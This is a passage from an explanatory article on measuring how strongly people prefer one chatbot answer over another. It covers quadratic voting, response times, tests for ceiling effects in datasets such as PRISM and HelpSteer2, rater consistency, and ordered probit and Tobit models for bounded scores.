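| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

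Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged importance and separated substance from style. Consistent with the theory, CDPO was less accurate than DPO on style but somewhat more accurate on substance and on the differences that labellers priced highly. Both methods picked the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO still lost most of the time, though its win rate was about 55% higher than DPO's in relative terms.

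Whitfill and Slocum don't give significance tests for these figures. The results also depended heavily on β, the weight that keeps a model close to its starting point. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO picked the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With β at 0.25, both picked it 34% of the time. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### Spending a budget of votes

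Quadratic voting also forces trade-offs, but with artificial credits instead of money. Each person gets a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. Casting v votes on one proposal uses v² credits, so one vote uses 1, two use 4 and three use 9. With 100 credits, a person could cast 10 votes on a single proposal, or 3 votes on each of ten with 10 credits left over.

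The rising price discourages people from spending everything on their favourite proposal. After v votes, the next one costs 2v + 1 credits. A person who gains u from each vote on a proposal will keep buying until the gain per credit is about equal everywhere, which makes the votes proportional to u. If fractions of a vote are allowed and the budget is B,

v(i) = u(i) × √(B / Σu²),

where Σu² adds up the squared strengths of all the person's preferences. If each vote cost one credit, the best plan would be to spend everything on the proposal with the largest u.

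Quadratic pricing comes from elections and other group decisions. As *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) recounts, Lalley and Weyl proved that under certain conditions only the quadratic price leads a group to the choice with the greatest total benefit. One condition is that everybody agrees on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome. A survey has no such outcome, so the proof doesn't cover surveys that use quadratic pricing.

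The budget also limits what the votes can show. Suppose three raters each have 100 credits for five comparisons and can buy only whole votes:

| Strengths of the five preferences | Votes | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 8, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 100 |
| 16, 10, 6, 2, 2 | 8, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 100 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 98 |

The second rater cares twice as much as the first about everything but casts the same votes. The third cares about all five comparisons as much as the first cares about one of them, but can't give each 8 votes because that would take 320 credits. Because votes must be whole numbers, the third rater also has to favour two comparisons at random to use up the credits. The number of votes a comparison gets therefore depends on the rest of the batch, much as a score does in Parducci's theory.

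A ceiling also remains, at the square root of the budget. For the gaps of 4.4 and 1.5 between the example answers, the formula gives 9.5 and 3.2 votes, in the same ratio. If C were worth 90, the gaps would be 85.4 and 1.5, and a rater limited to whole votes would cast 10 and 0.

Surveys of political opinion offer the best evidence on whether people use the votes as intended. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked Americans about ten policy proposals. They assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point Likert-style scale, 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 to both in turn. Quadratic voting took 29% longer than the scale, and people revised their answers about five times on average when voting, compared with once on the scale.

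About 42% of answers on the scale were at one of its two ends, and a similar share of the quadratic votes had a size of 3 or more. Afterwards, the researchers asked which issues people wanted information about so that they could take action. With either method, people who strongly supported a proposal asked for information about it about 42% of the time. But quadratic voting recovered differences within this group that the top of the scale had hidden, because people who cast more than 3 votes were more likely to ask than people who cast exactly 3.

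The study also exposed problems with the budget. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some voted on issues they felt neutral about just to use up leftover credits. People rated the experience of using the budget 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the scale, and some complained that the limit kept them from saying how they felt. Asking for information is also only a mild form of action, and a company, Collective Decision Engines, designed both survey instruments.

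Other experiments have checked people's answers against the donations they choose to make. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I Can Show What I Really Like*, compared quadratic voting with a Likert-style scale in two randomised experiments, one on public spending and one on video quality. Participants entered a draw for $35 and said how much of it they would donate to each option if they won. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than the scale did, provided people had enough credits. In a later summary, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) reports that small credit budgets did worse than medium and large ones. It also describes a preliminary third experiment in which neither quadratic prices without a budget nor a budget with a constant price per vote did better than the scale.

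In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) also tested a simpler alternative to quadratic voting, which was to add a question about how important each issue was to the respondent personally. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a seven-point scale, the same scale plus that question, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents could then donate part of a possible $100 prize to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some could write to their senators about real bills.

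All three methods predicted behaviour, including the plain scale. The difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the measure was significantly larger with quadratic voting than with the scale. In the later tasks, which had smaller samples, it was at least twice as large. Adding the importance question raised the difference by at most 50%, and the increase was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours quadratic voting, because few people reach the ends of its range. A large difference between the ends shows that the people there are unusually committed, but it doesn't prove that the votes predict behaviour better across the whole sample.

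The answers about equal pay for women and men show a clear ceiling effect. Nearly everyone strongly supported it on the rating scale. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes in favour, a difference that was mostly hidden on the scale. But quadratic voting needed a 90-second instruction video, and its dropout rate was 6%, compared with 1% for the other methods.

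Better measurement doesn't always change decisions. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* describes a pilot in Brisbane in which Bassetti, Chen and Dias sent city councillors survey results collected with one method or the other. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both groups, but with roughly 25 councillors, the pilot could have missed a real difference.

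In these experiments, people could consider the political issues or video settings side by side. Someone rating chatbot answers would have to ration votes across hundreds of comparisons they had not yet seen, or receive the comparisons in small batches with a separate budget for each. Separate budgets would give a batch of trivial differences as many votes as a batch of serious ones.

### Grading a preference, or comparing two

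A less demanding method is to ask raters whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models this with a single cut point τ, where a rater calls a preference strong if the gap in value is at least τ. With τ at 3, the rater in the example would call C over B strong and B over A weak. With τ at 1, both would be strong, and the answers would not show the difference between a gap of 4.4 and one of 1.5. Adding more grades helps, and a slider between the two answers allows finer distinctions still, but both have a maximum, and all gaps beyond it look the same. The paper argues that people find grades easier to give than exact values, and many preference datasets already include them.

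Raters may also disagree about what counts as strong. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the need for a shared cut point by having a labeller compare two preferences. Given that A beats B and that C beats D, the labeller says which is the clearer win. If it is A over B, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a labeller could say directly that the medical correction matters more than the spelling fix. Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinary comparisons can't reveal this. The answer is still ordinal, since it doesn't show whether the correction is worth two spelling fixes or five hundred, but many such judgements can narrow down the ratio. If the step from one answer to a second is as large as the step from the second to a third, the first and third are two equal steps apart,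 and a labeller can build a scale by adding more steps in the same way.

To train on these judgements, Chittepu and colleagues extend DPO with the loss

−log σ(m(strong) − m(weak)),

where m is the difference between the model's implied rewards for the two answers in a pair. The smaller difference acts as a margin that the larger one should exceed. They hold m(weak) fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Without limits on m(weak), training became unstable, so they cap it at a chosen maximum. Even here, then, a bound returns: once a weaker preference reaches the cap, the training target for the stronger one stops rising.

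The experiments used no human judgements of strength. In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues derived the strength labels from differences between UltraFeedback's scores, which language models had assigned. They trained Llama-3.2-3b, a small model from Meta, and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The new method won 62.4% of the time when the researchers paired preferences at random. A rival method that used the size of the score differences won 61.3%, so the ranking of strengths was about as useful as their sizes. Neither method could learn about differences in strength that the scores had missed.

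The results depended on how the pairs were chosen. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model predicted the preferred answer in 80.0% of test cases, compared with 71.2% for ordinary DPO, but its own answers won only 57.8% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues think that this version learned many weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, using a sample of 5,000. The new method won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the score-based method. People might find this task harder than a language model does. They would have to read up to two prompts and four answers for each judgement, although they could reuse comparisons they had already made.

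### Timing the choice

Response times take almost no effort to collect and don't require raters to think about preference strength. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary in favour of one option. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more, so easy choices take less time.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at ½ and −½. If evidence drifts at a rate equal to the gap d between the two answers, with random noise of variance 1 per unit of time, then

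P(better answer wins) = σ(d) and average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d).

Here tanh(d/2) equals 2σ(d) − 1, the difference between the better answer's chance of winning and the worse one's. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. The second adds information where choices have almost none left to give:

| Gap | Better answer wins | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.212 |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 0.111 |
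| 8.8 | 99.985% | 0.057 |

Doubling the gap d from 4.4 to 8.8 hardly changes the choices but nearly halves the average response time. Dividing the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen by twice the average response time gives d exactly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that when rewards are linear, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times can prevent this. Its experiments with preferences between images supported the theory.

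Response times could help even with ratings that have hit a ceiling. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) studied happiness surveys, where conclusions can depend on what a researcher assumes about the distribution of latent values. Their method assumes that people answer faster the further their latent value lies from a cut point, an effect they confirmed in an online survey. Response times therefore carry information even among people who gave the same answer. In the running example, B and C both score 5. B, at 4.6, lies just above the cut point of 4.5, so a rater should hesitate over it, while C, at 9, should get its 5 quickly. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the approach to other hidden quantities, including willingness to pay.

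Rating chatbot answers is a harder case because raters spend most of their time reading. If reading added 1 unit to the times in the table above, the totals for gaps of 4.4 and 8.8 would be 1.111 and 1.057, a difference of 5%. Variations in answer length and reading speed, or interruptions, could easily hide a difference that small.

### Three signals on one dataset

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) learns preference strength from noisy signals such as response time. It ranks each comparison by speed only against that rater's other comparisons, then trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster comparisons. The same method works with any other sign of preference strength.

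The method treats the ranking as a series of draws. The chance that comparison q comes next is e^s(q) divided by the sum of e^s over everything not yet ranked, where s is the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. An extra item with s fixed at 0 always comes last, which pushes all the gaps above zero. For two comparisons with gaps of 2 and 1, the order "2, then 1, then the extra item" has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49, and swapping the two comparisons gives 0.22. With one comparison in the ranking, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

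In simulations where response times reflected strength, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair. It records response times and whether each rater called the preference slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models 30 times with each signal and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

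Response times did poorly. MultiPref's raters also had to grade the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work masked the signal in the response times. Stated strength did better than response times or random rankings, but its lead of 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). With only two grades of strength, many comparisons by the same rater tie and can't be ranked against each other.

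Agreement among the four raters worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points. It also matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, although each of those pairs needed four judgements. But raters can agree on a weak preference as well as a strong one. All four would prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, just as they would prefer the safe medical advice. The gain may have come largely from giving less weight to pairs the raters disagreed on, which makes a reward model more accurate without teaching it which improvements matter most.

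## Checking collected ratings for a ceiling

Prices, votes and response times require new data, but many developers already have large sets of bounded scores. If many of those scores are at the top, the scale may have hidden real differences, or the answers may have been good. Some raters may also have clicked through without reading, and some scores may only reflect where a slider started. Four checks help tell these explanations apart, using the scores themselves, some direct comparisons and a few repeated items.

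### The four checks

The first thing to check is the share of ratings that are top scores, calculated separately for each rater and each model. An overall share of 30% could mean that every rater gives the top score to about 30% of answers, or that some raters give it to every answer and the others never do.

Next comes the spread within each prompt: the highest score minus the lowest among answers to the same question. The spread across a whole dataset can be misleading, because scores may vary widely between easy and hard prompts even if the answers to each easy prompt all tie. Some narrowing near the top is pure arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers with an average score of m can differ by at most

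2 × min(m − 1, 5 − m),

so a pair that averages 4.5 can't be more than one point apart.

For the third check, raters choose between answers that received equal scores. Raters who see B and C from the running example together pick C nearly every time, although both score 5. If C were worth 4.7, barely more than B, they would split almost evenly. Three raters who guess will all pick the same answer a quarter of the time, so only agreement above that rate counts as evidence of a real difference.

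Finally, the same people score some of the answers again, without knowing they are repeats. The table gives the results expected under each explanation.

| Check | True ceiling | Real satisfaction | Careless rating | Interface artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top scores | High for the best models, among most raters | The same | High for a few raters, whatever the model | Spikes at particular positions, for all models |
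| Spread within a prompt | Narrow only where answers are good | The same | Narrow everywhere, or wide with no pattern | Many identical scores at the starting position |
| Choice between tied answers | Raters agree on a winner, often a clear one | Raters split or see no difference | Raters split at random | Raters agree on a winner, even for ties in mid-scale |
| Second score for the same answer | Top scores mostly repeat | Top scores mostly repeat | Scores move at random, or never move | Scores jump to or from the starting position |

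A true ceiling and real satisfaction differ only in the third row. Scores alone can therefore suggest a ceiling, but only a direct comparison can confirm one. It also helps to compare tied pairs at every level of the scale. If raters find a winner as often among pairs that tied at 3 as among pairs that tied at 5, the ties come from rounding rather than a ceiling.

### PRISM: a slider with hidden numbers

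In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't tie each score to their earlier ones.

The scores spike at 1, 50 and 100. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people who never moved the slider, and the other two to people who dragged it to either end. Between the spikes the distribution is smooth, possibly because participants couldn't see the numbers and aim for a round one. The spikes remain when the researchers split the scores by demographic group, so they don't come from one unusual set of participants.

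A ceiling would produce a spike at 100, but the slider's design could more simply explain at least part of it. Dragging a slider until it stops takes less care than placing it at 96, and people did this at the bottom of the scale too. Ratings of 50 are harder to interpret because someone who found an answer mediocre leaves the same record as someone who skipped the question. Hiding the slider's handle until the person clicks would distinguish the two.

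Scores also changed during a conversation. The first message in each conversation received up to four answers, each from a different model. People used a wide range of the slider for these, and most people's scores centred near the middle or slightly above it. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone and gave two answers to each later message. For these later answers, the average score was higher, the gap between answers was smaller, and most scores fell in a narrow band towards the top.

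Kirk and colleagues explain the later scores by noting that people had narrowed the field to the model they liked best, and that its two answers differed only through the randomness in how a model picks its words. Without the earlier scores, this pattern might be mistaken for a ceiling. Selection alone can raise scores a lot. If four models' scores varied around an average of 55 with a standard deviation of 25, the highest of the four would average about 81. Later scores would be somewhat lower, because some models came first by luck, but they would stay well above 55.

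The arithmetic limit on spread doesn't explain the narrow gaps either, because two answers that average 80 on this slider can still be 40 points apart. Some people may have wanted to score an excellent later answer above 100, but PRISM can't show how many, because the software inferred each person's favourite from the scores and broke ties at random. A separate question about which answer was better would have allowed the third check.

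PRISM's opening survey is a useful control, because the same people used the same kind of slider to rate how much various qualities matter in a language model. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average for reflecting the person's own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The slider therefore doesn't push every score to the top, and the high ratings for factuality reflect real agreement that a model should get its facts right.

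### HelpSteer2: one full attribute and four with room

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the Nvidia dataset that the later comparison study built on. About 1,000 American raters scored 21,362 answers, two for each prompt, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Most of the answers came from stronger models than those used for Nvidia's earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), released seven months before.

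| Attribute | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Possible share of 4s, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 31–54% |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 38–58% |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 69–73% |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0–5% |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0–10% |

If the scores are whole numbers, the last column follows from the two before it. Every coherence score below 4 falls short by at least one point, and the average shortfall is 0.36, so at most 36% of the scores can be below 4. The standard deviation narrows the possibilities further. For helpfulness, the share of 4s must be between 31% (if all other scores are 3 or 0) and 54% (if all other scores are 2 or 1).

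Coherence ratings are clearly crowded at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that writing coherently is no longer a challenge for the stronger models, which would mean that the high ratings reflect answers that really do meet the criterion. That is plausible, since an answer that is already easy to follow from start to finish can hardly become more coherent. However, coherence ratings now distinguish few answers. Their correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second, and Wang and colleagues think this is because nearly all the answers are now coherent. Over the same period, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

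Raters also agreed less about coherence (final weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.43) than about helpfulness (0.79). The lower kappa could reflect bunched scores rather than careless rating, because weighted kappa, like the ICC, falls when scores bunch together, and about 70% of the coherence scores are 4s.

The helpfulness ratings show less sign of a ceiling. Their standard deviation grew from 0.98 to 1.27 while the models improved, whereas a tightening ceiling would have shrunk it. The collection method probably helped, because raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, partly so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. But the published scores are cleaner than the raw ones, because the company and its contractor discarded about half of all the ratings during quality control. At least 31% of the scores were also at the maximum, so many pairs could still have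 tied there.

### Ties that a comparison breaks

HelpSteer2 allows the third check because Wang and colleagues' follow-up, HelpSteer2-Preference, added direct choices between the paired answers. The second answer had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so about 27% were tied. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the ties, or about 12% of all pairs.

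Some of this agreement must be luck, because raters couldn't mark a pair as tied. Three raters who guessed would all agree a quarter of the time. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, so guesses would agree even more often if four or five people had judged it. If the 45.5% mixes real preferences with guesses that agree a quarter of the time, real preferences make up about 27% of the ties, or 7% of all pairs.

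The strength of preference that raters reported is better evidence about the ceiling. When raters called one answer much better, the two helpfulness scores differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases. If the top of the scale often hid large differences, many of these strong preferences would have come with equal scores, but at most 6.6% did. Raters may have adjusted their preferences to match the scores they had just given, so the check is not fully independent. It still suggests that the hidden differences in this dataset were mostly small. The answers came from models of 2024 or earlier, and stronger models could change the result if both answers received the top score more often.

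A less reassuring result comes from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and paid crowdworkers to score each answer from 1 to 7. Other crowdworkers compared the two answers in each pair directly and could call a tie. Four people judged each item. The scores and the direct comparisons gave the same result only 40.6% of the time:

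| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner both ways | 27.3% |
| Tie both ways | 13.3% |
| Tie on scores, winner in the direct comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner on scores, tie in the direct comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About 80% of the scores were above 4, and people gave many answers a perfect 7. Direct comparison produced a winner 67% of the time when the scores tied and 70% of the time when they differed. A tie was therefore almost no help in predicting whether people would see a difference when they looked at both answers together, which undermines the case for a ceiling based on the high scores and broken ties.

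Scores and direct comparisons matched in 40.6% of cases, not far above the 33% expected if they were unrelated. The main reason is probably that different people did the two tasks, 13 in each group. People who did the same task also disagreed a good deal. One person's score differed from the average of three others' by 1.08 points, and agreement on the direct comparisons was 62.7%. Mismatches between the tasks therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of the scale.

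Bansal and colleagues offer two further explanations. First, the answers seem to have been closer in quality in the pairs where scoring and comparison gave opposite winners. Scores in those pairs differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 in pairs where both methods gave the same winner. Second, people paid attention to different qualities in the two tasks. In one example, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them one at a time marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. A wider scale would not remove this kind of reversal.

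In a cleaner version of the experiment, the same people would do both tasks some days apart, and researchers would report how people broke ties at each score. If people broke ties at 7 more consistently than ties at 4 or 5, that would point to a ceiling.

### When a model gives the scores

According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), UltraFeedback has 255,864 answers from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored each one on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The paper averages the four scores to get a finer measure.

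Averaging four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 gives 17 possible values, a quarter of a point apart, but the maximum is still 5. The definition of the top score also limits which differences the ratings can show. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reserves a 5 on instruction-following for answers that meet all requirements, and a 4 for those with minor deviations. Two answers that meet every requirement should both get a 5, even if one is far more useful. GPT-4 would then have applied the scale correctly, and the tie would come from how the scale defines a 5.

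Model judges can also lose differences between answers even when they rarely give the top score. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same 1-to-7 scale as the crowdworkers and gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of answers. But most of its scores were 5s and 6s, and 57.4% of its pairs tied, compared with 40.8% for the crowdworkers. Counting ties within each prompt would reveal this bunching, which a count of top scores alone would miss.

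The repeated-item check also measures something different when the rater is a model. Scoring an answer twice with GPT-4 measures the randomness in its output. A model set to give its most likely response may give the same score nearly every time, which shows that the procedure is stable, but the score could still be consistently wrong about how much people value the answer.

OpenAssistant is an open dataset built by volunteers, and Wang and colleagues describe its crowd-sourced answers as varying widely in quality. In a collection like this, poor answers can fill the lower part of a histogram and hide the fact that the good answers to each prompt all tie at the top of the scale. The spread of ratings within each prompt is therefore a better test for a ceiling than the overall distribution, ideally with prompts grouped by the quality of their best answer.

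### Scoring the same answer twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any real preference. They draw on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues the answers were close to random. To look for similar randomness in chatbot ratings, they searched PRISM for people who had scored the same material more than once.

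The search began with 136 pairs of very similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, 65 also had identical answers, and 44 also came from the same model. In those 44 pairs, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the cases showed no underlying preference, because nobody could have a strong view about a greeting or a plain correct fact. In 14 cases, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the answer's merits differently each time. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got ratings of 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They attributed four cases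 to inattention or confusion and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They acknowledge that these labels rest on their own reading of the content.

The interface may explain more cases than this classification attributes to it. At least four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the value PRISM stored when someone didn't move the slider. One is a routine reply to a thank-you message, which scored 100 and 50, and another is the greeting. Some of the repeats may have appeared side by side, since later turns showed two answers from one model and short replies can easily be identical. A person who saw the same sentence twice might well have moved only one slider.

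The 44 cases show that large shifts happen but not how often, because the search excluded every pair of scores less than 15 points apart. The paper's other figures don't establish the rate either. Its main table counts 136 shifts among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. A robustness check finds a rate of about 55% among 43,933 pairs, but it seems to match only the prompts. If so, many of those pairs contain different answers to the same question, which a consistent person ought to score differently.

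The paper's second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how a limit on the scale can make raters look reliable. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which both averaged 6.2. People who see no harm in either question rate both near zero, so their scores have little room to differ. A ceiling has the same effect at the top of the scale, so the table of checks lists stable top scores under both a true ceiling and real satisfaction.

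A ceiling effect could also explain part of one of the paper's main results, the link between consistency and strictness. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unreliable raters are more permissive. But they measured consistency by how little a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's scores. If someone rates nearly every self-harm prompt between 95 and 100, their scores will vary little within that theme, however carefully they read.

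Planned repeats avoid most of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so at a 5% rate each person must score 300 to 400 items. PRISM's participants gave only about 46 scores each. In a study like that, repeats could measure typical noise across all participants but couldn't identify unreliable individuals.

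### Why noise limits finer scales

Finer steps add little precision when a rater's judgement varies, as the earlier rounding example showed. Having raters score the same answer more than once shows how much their judgement varies. If a person's scores for one answer are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, two of them differ by about 1.13s on average. The professional translators in the earlier experiment shifted by 5.9 points out of 100 on average when they scored a translation again, so their s was about 5.2 points.

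Suppose a developer wants to tell apart two answers that really differ by 5 points, and asks for a gap between the average scores of at least twice its standard error. The number of scores needed for each answer is then about

n = 8 × (s² + h²/12) / 5²,

where h is the size of the steps on the scale and h²/12 is the variance that rounding adds.

| Standard deviation of repeated scores | Scores needed with 1-point steps | Scores needed with 10-point steps |
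|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 32 | 35 |
| 20 | 128 | 131 |

Going from 11 available scores to 101 saves two or three ratings per answer in every row of the table. That is about a quarter of the ratings needed for raters as steady as the translators, but only 2% for the noisiest raters. Reducing the noise helps far more, since halving the standard deviation from 20 to 10 saves 96 ratings per answer. Kirk and colleagues made some allowance for noise when they ranked PRISM's models by setting a tie threshold of five points on the 100-point scale.

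Collecting more ratings helps only if raters have an opinion to average. If the person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no view of it, the variation is noise, and a finer slider would not make the scores more informative. Developers can drop such items, or ask only whether the reply is acceptable, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

At the top of the scale, though, noise can reveal a difference between two answers that a perfectly consistent rater would both score 5. If judgements of B (worth 4.6) and C (worth 9) vary with a standard deviation of one step, B lands above the 4.5 cut point for a 5 only 54% of the time, while C does so practically always. Over many ratings, C therefore gets nearly twice as many 5s. But an answer worth 12 would also score 5 practically every time, so averaging could never separate it from C.

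## Estimating differences that the scale does not show

The share of ratings at each score holds more information than the average, and a statistical model can use these shares to estimate positions on the line of latent values. The model needs an assumption about how the values are distributed, and near the top of a scale the estimates depend mostly on that assumption. Economists have argued for more than a decade about how far to trust such estimates, mostly in surveys of happiness, which use the same kind of bounded scales.

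### Ordered probit

Ordered probit builds on the earlier picture of cut points. The analyst assumes that the latent values behind a set of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The earlier formula for the chance of score k then becomes

Φ((t(k) − μ)/σ) − Φ((t(k−1) − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The inverse of Φ is the probit function, as *Ordinal Predicted Variable* explains, which gives the model its name. Software searches for the values of μ, σ and the cut points that make the recorded scores most probable. Latent values have no natural zero or unit, so the analyst must fix two of these numbers in advance.

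Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, fix the first two cut points at 0 and 1. One of their examples compares two groups of people on a three-point scale:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

In group 1, 55% of people lie below the cut point at 0 and 80% below the one at 1, so

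Φ(−μ/σ) = 0.55 and Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = 0.80.

A standard bell curve has 55% of its area below 0.126 and 80% below 0.842. Subtracting 0.126 from 0.842 gives 1/σ = 0.716, so σ is about 1.40 and μ about −0.18. The same steps for group 2 give a σ of 1.10 and a μ of −0.14. By this estimate, group 2 is happier on average, although it has fewer very happy people and just as many who are not too happy.

The bell curve's symmetry causes this odd result. To place 20% of group 1 above the top cut point, the model has to spread the group widely, and a symmetric curve that reaches further up also reaches further down. The survey gave no direct evidence that these additional miserable people exist. Standard software usually gives both groups the same spread, which ranks group 1 higher by 0.07 standard deviations. But with about 400 people in each group, a statistical test would reject the equal spread. The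 order of the two groups therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

On a three-point scale, nobody can check that assumption. Each group supplies two independent percentages and the model estimates two numbers from them, so it always fits exactly. Two groups rated on a five-point scale supply eight independent percentages, and the model estimates only six numbers (two means, two spreads and two remaining cut points). An analyst can then test whether bell curves fit the percentages, but cannot test the shape of those curves above the last cut point. If every distance above that point doubled, the model would fit the scores equally well, but the means would rise, most of all for the group with the best answers.

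The problem is worst for answers like C, which almost always get the top score. When every score in a sample is a 5, a higher latent value always fits slightly better, so the formula's best estimate is infinite. Software that returns a sensible number relies on an extra assumption, such as a prior belief that extreme values are rare.

### Tobit models for sliders

The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, suits scores on a slider. It treats every score below the maximum as the latent value itself and every score at the maximum as censored. On a slider from 0 to 100, a score of y contributes the height of the bell curve at y to the calculation, and a score of 100 contributes the whole area above 100:

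1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ).

Suppose raters' latent values for two answers vary with a standard deviation of 10, around means of 95 and 110.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent value | 95 | 110 |
| Share of scores at 100 | 31% | 84% |
| Mean recorded score | 93.0 | 99.2 |

The recorded means differ by 6 points and the latent means by 15. With enough ratings, a Tobit model recovers the 15-point difference, because the scores below 100 reveal the lower part of each bell curve and the model infers the rest from the curve's shape. But suppose the values above 100 didn't follow the curve, and the 84% of raters who gave the second answer a 100 all thought it was worth 101. Its mean latent value would then be about 100, but the recorded scores would be the same as before.

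Tobit also assumes that steps below the maximum are equal, which ordered probit does not. And it treats every 100 as a sign of high quality, so on a slider like PRISM's, where some people drag the handle to the end out of habit, it would estimate that the answers they rated this way were exceptionally good.

### Errors from averaging

Despite their assumptions, these models can avoid errors that come from comparing simple averages. Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that averages can create false differences, hide real ones, and put two groups in the wrong order. A ceiling can cause all three errors. In the next table, four AI systems give answers whose quality follows a bell curve, and a rater scores them with the running example's cut points, from 1.5 to 4.5.

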